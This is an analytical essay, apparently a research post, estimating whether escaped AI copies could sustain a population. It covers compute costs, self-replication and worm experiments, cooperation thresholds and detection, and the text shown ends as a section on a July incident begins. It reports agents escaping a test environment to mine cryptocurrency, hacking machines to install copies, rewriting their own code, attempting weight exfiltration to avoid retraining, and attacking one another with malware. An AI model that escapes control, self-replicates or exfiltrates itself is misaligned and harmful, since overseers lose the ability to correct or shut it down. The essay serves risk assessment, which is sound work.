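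Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions an experimental agent that got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Researchers linked to Alibaba reported this in December 2025. The incident is evidence that an agent can start a money-making activity by itself. But the agent didn't have to pay for its hardware, so the incident isn't evidence that the activity would cover the cost of renting it.

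Competition is a particular problem for a copy of an open-weight model. A customer who wants Qwen3.6-27B to do a job can rent a card and run it for $1.46 an hour, so they have little reason to pay a rogue copy much more. A stolen private model could offer something customers cannot easily get elsewhere, but it would probably cost far more to run.

A copy that runs on hacked machines or a sympathiser's computer has almost no monthly costs, so it can survive without earning money. Its R then depends mainly on how long it keeps its access and how many more machines it can reach.

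### METR's estimates and three objections

METR's 2024 threat model included rough estimates of the money and hardware that rogue agents might get. If they took 5 per cent of the market for business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also estimated that gaming graphics cards, which are sold to the public, made up about 10 per cent of the computing power then available for running AI models.

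If the fraud brought in $300 million a year and the agents spent it all on rent, they could run about 390 copies of Kimi K3 or 23,500 copies of Qwen3.6-27B at late-2026 prices. This is an estimate of how large an established population could become. It is of little use for judging a lone founder's prospects, because the founder has to pay its first month's rent before it has any share of a market.

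The sceptic in the 2024 debate objected that governments and companies could restrict paid computing. So far, shortages have probably done more than rules to keep buyers out. According to SemiAnalysis, H100s offered without a long contract were sold out from February to April 2026, and customers who had them were unwilling to give them up. A new customer with no credit history would presumably be near the back of the queue. Small hardware was easier to find, at least later in the year. In November, overfeed.news counted 15 offers for one version of the 96-gigabyte card.

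Another objection is that large models need specialised clusters. Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight B300s, but most other hardware has less memory per chip. Yotta Labs (2026) points out that eight 192-gigabyte chips can barely hold the weights and leave no room for the model to work. The cloud company Lambda spreads one copy across 16 chips in two servers linked by very fast networking, and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* lists a version that uses 32 older H200s.

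Ordinary networking might be enough to run a large model across several servers, though inefficiently. One participant in the 2024 debate considered a model with ten trillion parameters, split across 20 servers with eight H100s each and connected at one gigabyte per second. The participant thought this would probably work, but would use only 20 to 25 per cent of the chips' capacity. At October 2026 prices, those 160 chips would cost about $320,000 a month. Lacking a specialised cluster therefore looks more like a large extra cost than an absolute barrier, but few copies starting alone could afford it.

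Cybersecurity experts also told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would look suspicious. This is a good objection for large models such as Kimi K3, whose files would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a one-gigabit connection. It is much weaker for the compressed Qwen3.6-27B, which would take less than three minutes. People had also downloaded Lna-Lab's version about 35,000 times, so one more download would hardly stand out.

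The world's supply of hardware has grown quickly since METR made its estimates. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power had grown 2.6 times. Gaming cards therefore probably make up a smaller share of the total than in 2024. But Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated that demand was growing roughly tenfold a year, so the amount of spare hardware may not have grown. A rogue copy would have to outbid legitimate customers or use machines they don't want.

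The *Rogue Replication Timeline* has about 100,000 copies running by November 2026. If each were the size of Kimi K3, they would need 800,000 B300s and cost $6.3 billion a month. That is more than half of the roughly 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 in its GB300 systems, which use the same generation of chip. Running 100,000 copies of a model small enough to fit on the 96-gigabyte card would cost about $106 million a month, which is still a lot of money but more plausible. A rogue population of that size would almost certainly consist of small models.

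### One stolen file, many founders

The size of a rogue population's founding group depends more on the available hardware than on the number of escapes. A shipment of insects arrives with a fixed number of founders, but whoever controls a stolen set of weights can start as many copies as they have hardware for. One escaped file with access to 80 B300s could become ten running copies of Kimi K3 in a day. Ten escapes with only eight B300s between them could keep just one copy running.

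The number of founders a budget pays for also depends on the model. For $63,000 a month, a rogue operator could run one copy of Kimi K3, two of GLM-5.2 or about 60 of Qwen3.6-27B. If R were 1.1 for all three and the copies' fates were independent, the chance that at least one line lasted would be 9 per cent for Kimi K3, 17 per cent for GLM-5.2 and over 99 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B. But Qwen3.6-27B, the smallest model, would probably have a lower R because it is less capable. If its R were below one, all 60 lines would die out.

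Compression can let the same hardware hold more founders. Hugging Face's *GLM 5.3 W4A8* describes a compressed version of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, that takes up 372 gibibytes instead of 704. A server with eight H200s can hold two copies of the compressed model but only one of the original.

Many agents can also run at once on a single set of weights. Epoch AI modelled a rack of 72 chips running Kimi K2.6, an earlier model with a trillion parameters. In theory, the rack's total output would stop rising at about 870 simultaneous users making short requests, or about 130 making the longer requests typical of agents. A rogue AI that controlled the rack could therefore have about 130 agents earning money or looking for more hardware, which would make the rack's rent easier to pay.

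Those 130 agents would all stop if the rack's owner switched it off, so they would not be independent founders. Separate servers rented through one account have the same weakness, since the hosting company can close the account.

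## What replication experiments have measured

Since 2025, several research groups have tested whether an AI agent can set up a working copy of a model on another machine. Their results are the closest thing to a measured birth rate for AI systems, but they include almost no deaths. The researchers supplied the hardware, nobody tried to shut the copies down, and the longest trials lasted only a week. R depends on deaths as well as births, so calculating it from one of these success rates requires assuming how many attempts a copy makes before it stops.

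### Breaking in and installing a model

RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, measured the steps of replication separately, never all in one run. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of RepliBench's 20 kinds of task. The same year, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University tested the complete process. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, copied itself 70 per cent of the time, though the researchers had already given it access to the second machine.

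*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published by Palisade Research in May 2026, tested whether agents could get that access themselves. Each agent started on one machine and had to break into another with a single security weakness that was fairly easy to exploit. It then had to install a language model there, along with the software and instructions that turn a model into an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

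| Agent | Model it installed | Success, excluding refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

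The 81 per cent is the rate at which a strong model installed a weaker one. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so Palisade had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 33 per cent for Qwen3.6-27B is a better guide to whether a population could sustain itself, because that model was copying itself. It comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be between 22 and 47 per cent.

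Palisade's main figures leave out runs in which the model refused to attack the target. That makes sense in a test of ability, but a refusal produces no copy, so the right-hand column, which includes those runs, is closer to a birth rate. It may be too low for later generations, because refusals depended partly on how Palisade worded the instructions, and a parent can pass its instructions on. A line that started with wording the model accepts would probably have fewer refusals.

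Most of the recent improvement has been in the step after the break-in, installing a large model on an unfamiliar machine. This step is tedious and can go wrong in many ways. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, took control of the target in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29.

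Palisade also tested whether copies could copy themselves again. It started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one set of instructions and set up vulnerable machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy broke into the next machine through a different weakness, installed itself there and passed the instructions on. The copy in India was working after 2 hours and 41 minutes, and Palisade then stopped the trial.

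With a one-in-three chance of success at each step, three successes in a row would happen about 4 per cent of the time. The chain therefore shows that an AI's descendants can reproduce, but not that they usually do. Each copy also had only one target, so it could have at most one offspring, and a population needs some members to have more than one.

In a longer series of trials with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate excluding refusals fell from 19 per cent in the first generation to 9 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. The later copies took control of their targets in well over 90 per cent of runs, compared with 64 per cent in the first generation, but they failed more often at installation. The targets differed between generations, which may explain the whole decline. But each copy also started from the setup its parent had left, so a bad installation could have made the next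 copy less capable even though the weights were identical.

Palisade acknowledges that its targets were easy. They had suitable chips and none of the defensive software that companies normally use, and the agent had the address of the machine it was supposed to attack. Palisade thinks the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough.

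### A week on an undefended network

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing a single founder. The team built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and controlled it with an open-weight model small enough to run on one chip. They ran the experiment 15 times for seven days each, starting every run with one agent on one machine.

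The network's 33 other machines were all virtual and imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. After a week, the worm had copied itself to 20.4 of them on average, give or take 3.2. The longest line of descent reached seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

None of the 15 founders seems to have failed. If the 3.2 is a standard deviation, as that notation usually indicates, one run stuck at zero would have pushed it above 5, whatever happened in the other 14. The same calculation implies that every run reached at least nine machines.

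The worm survived all 15 runs, but this does not establish a lone founder's odds on a defended network. Guan and colleagues planted at least one weakness in every machine and installed no antivirus or other active defence. In the birth-death process, a line whose copies never stop cannot die out, however slowly they reproduce. A much less capable worm would therefore also have survived all 15 runs, although it would have spread to fewer machines.

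Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the code it wrote. If one copy failed, another could try the same machine again later. These failures only delayed the worm, whereas on a defended network each one might have alerted somebody.

The copies also depended on shared chips. Guan and colleagues designated only five of the 33 machines as having a chip that could run the model, and copies elsewhere were meant to send their questions to a machine that had one. In practice, to save hardware, the team ran the model for every copy on a shared pool of chips, so switching off that pool would have stopped the whole population. In a separate test, the worm installed its own model along with the rest of its software in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. In the main trials, 88 per cent of takeovers led to a new copy, so copies that need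 their own model would probably multiply more slowly.

The family trees from these runs cannot be used to work out R. Every copy except the founder has exactly one parent, so dividing new copies by total copies gives a number just below one for any line with a single founder. Here, 20.4 new copies out of 21.4 in total gives 0.95. The number of copies also rose at a roughly steady pace at first and then slowed, whereas a constant R would have made growth accelerate as more copies joined in. The copies took about five days to reach half the machines. They probably took over the easy machines first, which left a growing number of copies competing for the hard ones.

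Another result suggests that such a worm could last longer than an ordinary one. The team included three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended, and gave the worm published information about those flaws. It took full control of these machines in 41 of 67 attempts. An ordinary worm runs out of new victims once people fix the flaws it was built to use, but this one could switch to new flaws as people published them.

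The worm also sometimes rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, although nobody had told it to improve itself. Guan and colleagues could no longer rely on its logs, so they checked each machine independently. Such changes would supply the variation that natural selection needs if copies pass them on. The trials were too short to show whether inherited changes make a population better at surviving.

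David Lie, a Toronto professor who did not take part directly, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" to develop countermeasures.

### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies, and the copies in the Toronto study that ran their own model, needed data-centre or workstation chips. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether small models could make do with less powerful hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 was too large for a single TV box, so the researchers split it across 15 boxes. Each box cost about $55, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026).

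The 15 boxes together produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, typically about three quarters of an English word, so this is roughly 25,000 words a day. The Toronto worm queried its model hundreds of times for each machine it attacked. If a copy running on the TV boxes had to query its model 300 times and wrote 300 tokens each time, the writing alone would take almost three days. This is consistent with Zhou and Freeman's projection that the number of copies would double over a period of days.

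To test copying, Anthropic set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, put a worm on one of them and told it to spread. GLM-5.2 reached all eight machines in four of five trials, and no other open-weight model completed the whole process. Smaller models could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected that Anthropic had "engineered" the experiment to succeed. Nolan reports three of his reasons: Anthropic's own test software launched the AI programs, the instructions told them to spread, and the target machines required no password. Kurtzer also argued that the trial involved no hacking, agency or self-replication. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher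 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and the journalist Brandon Vigliarolo.

Kurtzer is right that the trial did not show a model sustaining itself on small devices. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Even its compressed version would need the memory of about 140 TV boxes with 4 gigabytes each. Turning off the server would have ended the outbreak. The lack of passwords also made it easier to spread, and Anthropic itself describes the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The objection that the model was told to spread is less important, because a person who releases a worm on purpose would also tell it to spread. The smaller models failed even under these easy conditions, which makes their failure more informative.

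This failure may reflect a harder task than the one in which Palisade found that Qwen3.6-27B could copy itself. Palisade's agent knew which machine to attack, and that machine had a powerful chip and ordinary server software. Anthropic's agents had to find other machines and get a model working on hardware that was not designed to run one. A small model may therefore be able to spread among well-equipped servers before it can spread among household devices, although there are far fewer such servers.

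Anthropic roughly estimates that small models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026, a few weeks from now, if they keep improving at their historical rate. Even if they do, they will only have matched it on a network with no passwords. Zhou and Freeman say that small models able to carry their own weights from device to device "may be possible soon after". Anthropic nevertheless advises people to "prepare to deal with a world where they are here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

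Later copies may also do better by learning from earlier ones. When small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A lone founder has no notes, so its line would be least likely to succeed when it had the fewest members. If copies made two attempts each on average and the setup were the only obstacle, R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, would start at 0.9 and rise to about 1.7. Most lines would still die out early, but a line that lasted a few generations could start to grow.

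### Replicating without being asked

People told the agents in the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic trials to copy themselves, so the trials measured ability, not inclination. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests, even though models' measured ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025.

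Researchers have produced attempts at self-copying by changing a model's circumstances. In one experiment, they trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The setting was staged, so these attempts are evidence of what the model would try, not of whether it would succeed.

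A model may also use replication to finish its assigned work. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes an Anthropic experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to move the same software to a different programming language. Their jobs conflicted, and they released self-replicating programs against one another. The programs were ordinary malware, not copies of Claude, but the experiment suggests that identical copies with different instructions can attack one another. A rogue population could lose members that way, but none of the replication trials measured this.

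### Turning a success rate into R

Suppose a copy makes a attempts a day, each attempt has a probability p of producing a new running copy, and a share d of copies stop each day. A copy lasts 1/d days on average, so:

R = (a × p)/d

If a copy makes one attempt a day, R is above one only if the success rate is higher than the daily loss rate. The table below uses Qwen3.6-27B's success rate of 33 per cent in Palisade's trials, then a tenth of that rate in case real machines are much harder to break into. Under the birth-death formula, the chance that a single copy's descendants last is 1 − 1/R.

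| Copies lost per day | Average attempts per copy | R at 33% success | Chance the line lasts | R at 3.3% success | Chance the line lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 33 | 97% | 3.3 | 70% |
| 5% | 20 | 6.7 | 85% | 0.67 | 0% |
| 20% | 5 | 1.7 | 40% | 0.17 | 0% |
| 50% | 2 | 0.67 | 0% | 0.07 | 0% |

The same laboratory result is therefore compatible with both near-certain survival and certain extinction. Even if we knew that 20 per cent of copies stopped each day, the small number of trials would leave a lot of doubt. Palisade's 48 runs are compatible with success rates from 22 to 47 per cent. At those rates, R would be between 1.1 and 2.4, and a single founder's line would have about an 8 to 58 per cent chance of lasting.

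One attempt a day is also a guess. Palisade's agents took 30 to 60 minutes to copy themselves, so a copy that always had another target could make an attempt every hour. At that pace, with a 20 per cent daily loss rate and a 33 per cent success rate, R would be 40. No population could sustain that growth, because it would soon run out of suitable machines. How often a copy finds a new target probably matters more than how quickly it can attack one, but neither Palisade nor the Toronto team tested the search for rare targets.

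Trying more often could also get a copy caught. If each attempt has a probability c of ending in the copy's discovery and removal, the formula becomes:

R = (a × p)/(d + a × c)

R can't exceed p/c, however many attempts a copy makes. With a success rate (p) of 33 per cent and a risk (c) of 10 per cent per attempt, the limit is 3.3. If the risk is 40 per cent, the limit is 0.83 and the population dies out, whether the copies act quickly or hide for months between attempts. In the experiments, c was close to zero.

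Claude Opus 4.6's 81 per cent success rate cannot go directly into the formula, because its offspring were copies of Qwen3.5-122B, which copied itself in only 19 per cent of attempts. If every agent made three attempts, Opus would start 2.4 copies on average, but each of those would start fewer than 0.6, so the line would die out after about six copies in all. Even with a very capable founder, a line's survival depends on how well the offspring can copy themselves.

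Losses also lengthen the projected doubling time. Nolan reports that Anthropic estimates a doubling every few days. Suppose the number of copies would double every three days if none stopped. If 10 per cent stop each day, doubling takes a little over five days, and if 20 per cent stop, it takes about three weeks. If more than 23 per cent stop each day, the population shrinks.

If each copy of a model is spread across household devices, the population could easily lose copies fast enough to die out. A copy that needs 15 TV boxes stops when anyone unplugs one. If each box had a 1 per cent chance of being unplugged each day, 14 per cent of copies would stop daily and the population would still grow. At 2 per cent, 26 per cent would stop daily and the population would die out. A program that could move its work to spare boxes would stop less often, but it would first have to take over the spares.

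## Whether copies need company to grow

The R values from the replication trials assume that a copy does equally well alone or among other copies. If copies help one another, R rises with their number, and an AI model that could never found a population from one copy might do so from a hundred. Crawley and Tanaka built a simple mathematical model to find out how many copies would be needed.

### From one success rate to a critical size

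Crawley and Tanaka divide time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt to add new copies. Without cooperation, each of N copies makes its own attempt. An attempt succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ copies on average, and a share μ of existing copies stop during the interval. The expected change over one interval is:

κqN − μN = N(κq − μ)

N cancels out, so growth depends only on whether q is greater than μ/κ. This is the same as requiring R, which here is κq/μ, to be above one. If each success adds one copy and a fifth of copies stop in each interval, more than 20 per cent of attempts must succeed for the population to grow.

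When the copies cooperate, all N work on one shared attempt. It succeeds with probability p(N), and a success adds κN copies. The population grows if p(N) exceeds μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit. The threshold is the same as before, but the success rate can now rise as the group gets bigger.

To estimate how fast it rises, they treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Searching one step deeper multiplies the work by a fixed factor, and they assume that it also removes a fixed fraction of the remaining failures. If twice as many copies do twice as much useful work, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by the same percentage:

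p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate of a group of known size, N_ref, and β measures how much cooperation helps. With a β of 0.035, doubling the group cuts the chance of failure by only 2.4 per cent. The critical population size is the N at which p(N) equals p_crit. Setting them equal and rearranging gives:

(N_crit/N_ref)^β = (1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit))^(1/β)

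In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10 per cent of the time, growth requires a success rate of 20 per cent, and β is 0.035. The fraction is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying that by 16 gives a critical size of about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could not sustain itself, although 500 of the same agents could.

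If a single agent has the 10 per cent success rate, N_ref is 1 and the critical size falls to about 29. The table shows how the success rate and R change with group size in each case.

| Running copies | Success rate if 16 agents manage 10% | R | Success rate if one agent manages 10% | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.04 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 10% | 0.50 | 18% | 0.92 |
| 100 | 16% | 0.78 | 23% | 1.17 |
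| 1,000 | 22% | 1.11 | 29% | 1.47 |

A lone escaped copy is below the threshold in both cases. In the first, it is close to helpless, although the 0.8 per cent figure comes from extending the curve below its smallest group size. In the second, it would make an average of half a new copy before stopping, and would need 28 companions to break even. If one agent succeeded more than 20 per cent of the time, there would be no threshold, and a lone copy's descendants could grow in number from the start.

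In these equations, company helps because more copies do more searching, so a lone copy could in principle match 29 copies by searching for 29 times as long. But if it has a 20 per cent chance of being stopped in each interval, its chance of lasting that long is only about 0.15 per cent. A copy on much faster hardware, or one that nobody was looking for, would have a better chance.

### How firm the numbers are

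Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy and don't claim that real populations have a threshold of 463 or 29. These figures are extremely sensitive to the inputs, because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is nearly 29 in the example. If one agent succeeds 10 per cent of the time, increasing the loss rate by half would raise p_crit from 20 to 30 per cent and the critical size from 29 to about 1,300. Reducing the loss rate by a quarter would lower the critical size to about five.

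The value of β is no better known. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol agents working in groups of one, four and sixteen on two benchmarks. SEC-Bench Pro tests whether agents can produce working exploits of known software flaws, and BrowseComp tests them on difficult web searches. Neither involves starting new copies. On SEC-Bench Pro, β was between 0.025 and 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. That range alone would put the critical size between 6 and 111 in the single-agent example. On BrowseComp, β was between 0.11 and 0.33, and two or three copies would be enough.

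Three group sizes are also too few to show what happens in a group of a thousand. If a shared message channel or a central coordinator becomes a bottleneck, extra copies eventually stop helping. In Crawley and Tanaka's version of this case, the threshold rises from 463 to about 550, and if β is below about 0.026, no population grows at any size. Their lowest estimate of β from the exploit benchmark was just under that. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, is sceptical that large numbers of agents working in parallel become dramatically more capable. If Naam is right, small groups of weak copies would be unlikely to grow into strong ones, but a copy that can already sustain its own line would be unaffected.

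The assumption that a success adds κN copies matters just as much. It fits a password that lets every copy start new ones at once, but not a single hacked server with room for a fixed number. Suppose a success always adds five copies, however many are searching, and a fifth of copies stop in each interval. A lone copy with a 10 per cent success rate would add 0.5 copies per interval on average and lose 0.2. Sixteen cooperating copies would add 0.9 and lose 3.2. The population would hover around three or four copies until it died out by chance, and cooperating on one shared attempt would be a mistake.

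Copies that share an attempt also succeed or fail together, so a typical group can shrink even when the average population doesn't. Suppose a success doubles the population and a fifth of copies stop in every interval. At a success rate of 20 per cent, the average population stays constant. But one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or about 0.74, so a typical group shrinks by about a quarter every five intervals while a few lucky ones grow enormously. A typical group would need a success rate of about 27.5 per cent to grow. In the single-agent example, reaching that rate takes about 485 copies, compared with 29 for a 20 per cent rate. If the gains and losses per interval were both a tenth as large, about 38 copies would be enough. Small, frequent gains are therefore much safer for a population than rare, large ones.

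Crawley and Tanaka assume an unlimited supply of hosts. A shortage would limit the population, and if that limit were below the critical size, the population would die out however well its copies cooperated. This would happen to a model that needed 463 copies to start growing but could reach only 200 suitable machines.

### If larger groups attract attention

Crawley and Tanaka also hold the loss rate constant in their equations and don't calculate what would happen if larger groups were easier to detect. The effect could be large, because cooperation raises the success rate so slowly.

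In the single-agent example, if each doubling of the population makes copies 3 per cent more likely to stop in a given interval, the critical size rises from 29 to about 180. If the increase is 5 per cent per doubling, the population does not grow at any size, and R peaks at about 0.91. Defenders would not need to be very vigilant to produce this second case, because a copy in a population of a thousand would be only about 1.6 times as likely to stop as a lone copy.

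The effect of detection might instead stay small until the population was large and then rise steeply. The result would resemble another of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, in which the burden of coordination eventually outweighs the benefits of extra copies. There, a population grows only when its size is between 761 and 2,610. A larger one shrinks back towards the upper limit and stays there, so defences that improve only in response to large numbers could contain a rogue population without removing it.

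Cooperation might also lower the loss rate, and so reduce the critical size, if copies warned one another about new security measures. Nobody has measured whether greater visibility or better warnings would matter more.

### Crossing the threshold by luck

A population that starts below its critical size can still survive, because a few early successes can push it above that threshold. *Expansion or extinction* (Kang and Lanchier, 2010) describes simulations by other researchers in which populations that started just below their threshold sometimes established themselves, and did so more often the closer they started to it. *Stochastic models of population extinction* reports that, near the threshold, the risk of extinction depends strongly on starting size.

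The birth-death process can put numbers on this for AI copies that start others one at a time. Let R(j) be the value of R when there are j copies, and let w(k) be 1/R(1) × 1/R(2) × … × 1/R(k), with w(0) equal to 1. The chance that a population starting with n copies lasts is:

[w(0) + w(1) + … + w(n − 1)] / [w(0) + w(1) + w(2) + …]

The sum in the denominator is infinite, but its terms eventually become tiny because R is above one in large groups. If R is the same at every size, the formula reduces to 1 − (1/R)ⁿ. With the values from the single-agent example, a lone copy has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of founding a lasting population. Ten copies have a 3 per cent chance, 29 copies about 42 per cent and 60 copies about 95 per cent. A group exactly at the threshold is therefore slightly more likely to fail than to succeed.

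Those odds are poor for one escape but not for a founder that can start many copies at once. At late-2026 rental prices, 29 small copies would cost about $32,000 a month. Somebody who released an agent on purpose could pay that, and an agent that broke into a large company's cloud account might not have to pay. A frontier model would cost far more, at about $29 million a month for 463 copies of Kimi K3.

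Repeated escapes could have the same effect if the escaped copies found one another. *Colonization of a territory by a stochastic population* (2015) analyses a population with a strong Allee effect and slow immigration. The population stays small for a long time, until a rare run of luck takes it over the threshold, and then it grows rapidly and almost predictably. With faster immigration, it can cross the threshold without that luck. In the single-agent example, if a success doubles the population and a fifth of copies stop in each interval, the population below the threshold has a net loss of at most about 0.3 copies per interval. One new escape every three intervals would be enough to push the average population past the threshold.

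Cooperation between copies would change the odds for repeated escapes. If each copy has the same independent chance of success, fifty failed escapes don't improve the chances of the fifty-first. If copies cooperate, an escape that would fail alone may succeed with help from survivors of earlier ones. But the copies would have to recognise one another without revealing themselves to investigators, and a copy with no arranged meeting place might never find any others.

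### What a laboratory could measure

Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", in which a laboratory runs progressively larger groups of agents in a controlled environment and measures how their success rate changes. They also recommend keeping deployments below the estimated critical size and re-estimating that size for every new model. They note that OpenAI had about 10,000 agents working at once on a famous mathematics problem, Navier–Stokes, while its published results on security-related tasks covered groups of at most 16.

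Such tests would show how much cooperation helps, but they could not measure the loss rate, which depends on hosting companies, banks and security teams outside the laboratory. The critical size changes so much when the loss rate changes by a quarter or a half that a laboratory could measure everything about its own agents and still not know whether 20 copies or 2,000 would be dangerous.

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) proposes three indicators for assessing AI risks in general, derived from population and ecosystem models. Regulators can use such indicators to see when conditions are becoming more favourable to a population, provided that somebody measures the quantities they depend on. The indicators are less suited to predicting whether a particular escape will last, because that also depends on how many copies the founder can start and on luck in the first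 few days, which a general risk indicator would not capture.

### Variation and selection

Even if a small population cannot sustain itself at first, it might improve before it dies out. *Personality self-replicators* predicts this for agents whose character is stored in a few text files. An agent mutates whenever it edits those files or adds to its history, and versions better at spreading become more common. The essay argues that such agents can change a great deal and still work, within limits set by their language model. It recommends stopping them early, because a population that has begun to evolve may be much harder to remove.

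One commenter on the essay expected agents to consider what changes would help them operate better and then deploy copies with those changes, so that related agents would soon fill the original niche and all adjacent ones. The essay's author thought this was an excellent point, but could also imagine futures with only a handful of such agents and little mutation for a while. Another commenter feared that evolution could make a population of uncontrolled agents as dangerous as a single self-improving AI. The author was less sure, because many evolving lineages go extinct and much would depend on how the average altered copy compared with its parent.

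Experiments with tiny language models suggest that random mutations are usually harmful. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested a 1,791-byte program that trains a new model on the program's own text. The new model then writes the program from memory, and any errors it makes are mutations. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring were exact copies. The other 17 had errors that stopped them reproducing. If a rogue population with an R of 1.25 lost that share of its offspring, its R would fall to about 0.9 and it would die out.

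When Hintze added comments (text the computer ignores) to the program, some harmless errors appeared in them and passed to later generations. Selection also improved the small replicators in further tests. But selection tends to reduce mutation, and a language model can eliminate its own mutation by copying its files exactly, and then it stops evolving. Errors probably do less harm in an agent's notes and instructions than in code, since a misspelt word there rarely matters.

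An agent can also improve without selection. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) separates Darwinian evolution, in which selection acts on existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later agents inherit what earlier ones learned. A lone founder can't benefit from Darwinian evolution because there are no other variants to select from. It can still learn from a failed attempt and pass the lesson to its first offspring, as the small models in Anthropic's trials did through their notes.

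Whether such improvements arrive in time depends on how close R is to one. Suppose that one new copy in a hundred has an inherited change that raises R to 2. In the birth-death process, a lone founder with an R of 0.5 would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a lasting line, because its line would produce only one descendant on average before dying out. With an R of 0.9, the chance would be about 3 per cent. If deliberate planning made helpful changes ten times as common, these chances would rise to about 4 and 13 per cent. Adaptation could therefore rescue some lines that were already close to sustaining themselves, but would seldom save a weak founder.

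Improvement and cooperation may also conflict. Crawley and Tanaka assume that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows, and that the agents pool their discoveries. A variant that used the others' discoveries but kept its own secret might spread faster than its relatives, and if it became common, the population would lose the benefit of its size.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defend their earlier warning about "evolvable AI" against the objection that they had overstated how close AI is to evolving outside human control. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, and argue that the possible harm is serious enough to justify regulation before the timing is certain. Such harm may be a good reason to regulate, but it isn't evidence that an escaped copy would adapt quickly enough to survive. Müller and colleagues also say that the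 self-copying seen so far is not yet a result of evolution.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept the distinction that Müller and colleagues draw between "breeder" settings, where people control which systems reproduce, and open "ecosystem" settings, where they do not. But they argue that regulators have no measurable way to tell when a system has become capable enough of evolving to need special controls. An escape would immediately move a system from a breeder setting to an ecosystem setting, whether or not it was capable of evolving there.

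## How soon an escape is noticed

People can't shut down a copy they don't know about, so a rogue population's early losses depend partly on the detection delay, the time between an introduction and its discovery by someone able to act. The first real figures for that delay come from the AI incidents of 2026 and range from a couple of days to more than three months, even though the agents made little effort to hide from people.

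None of these incidents is known to have been an introduction in the strict sense, because nobody has reported weights leaving in any of them. The agents acted outside their environments over a network connection, while the models apparently kept running where their operators had put them.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The July attack is the best documented case, because OpenAI published a technical report on it on 26 August and outside investigators published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) the same day.

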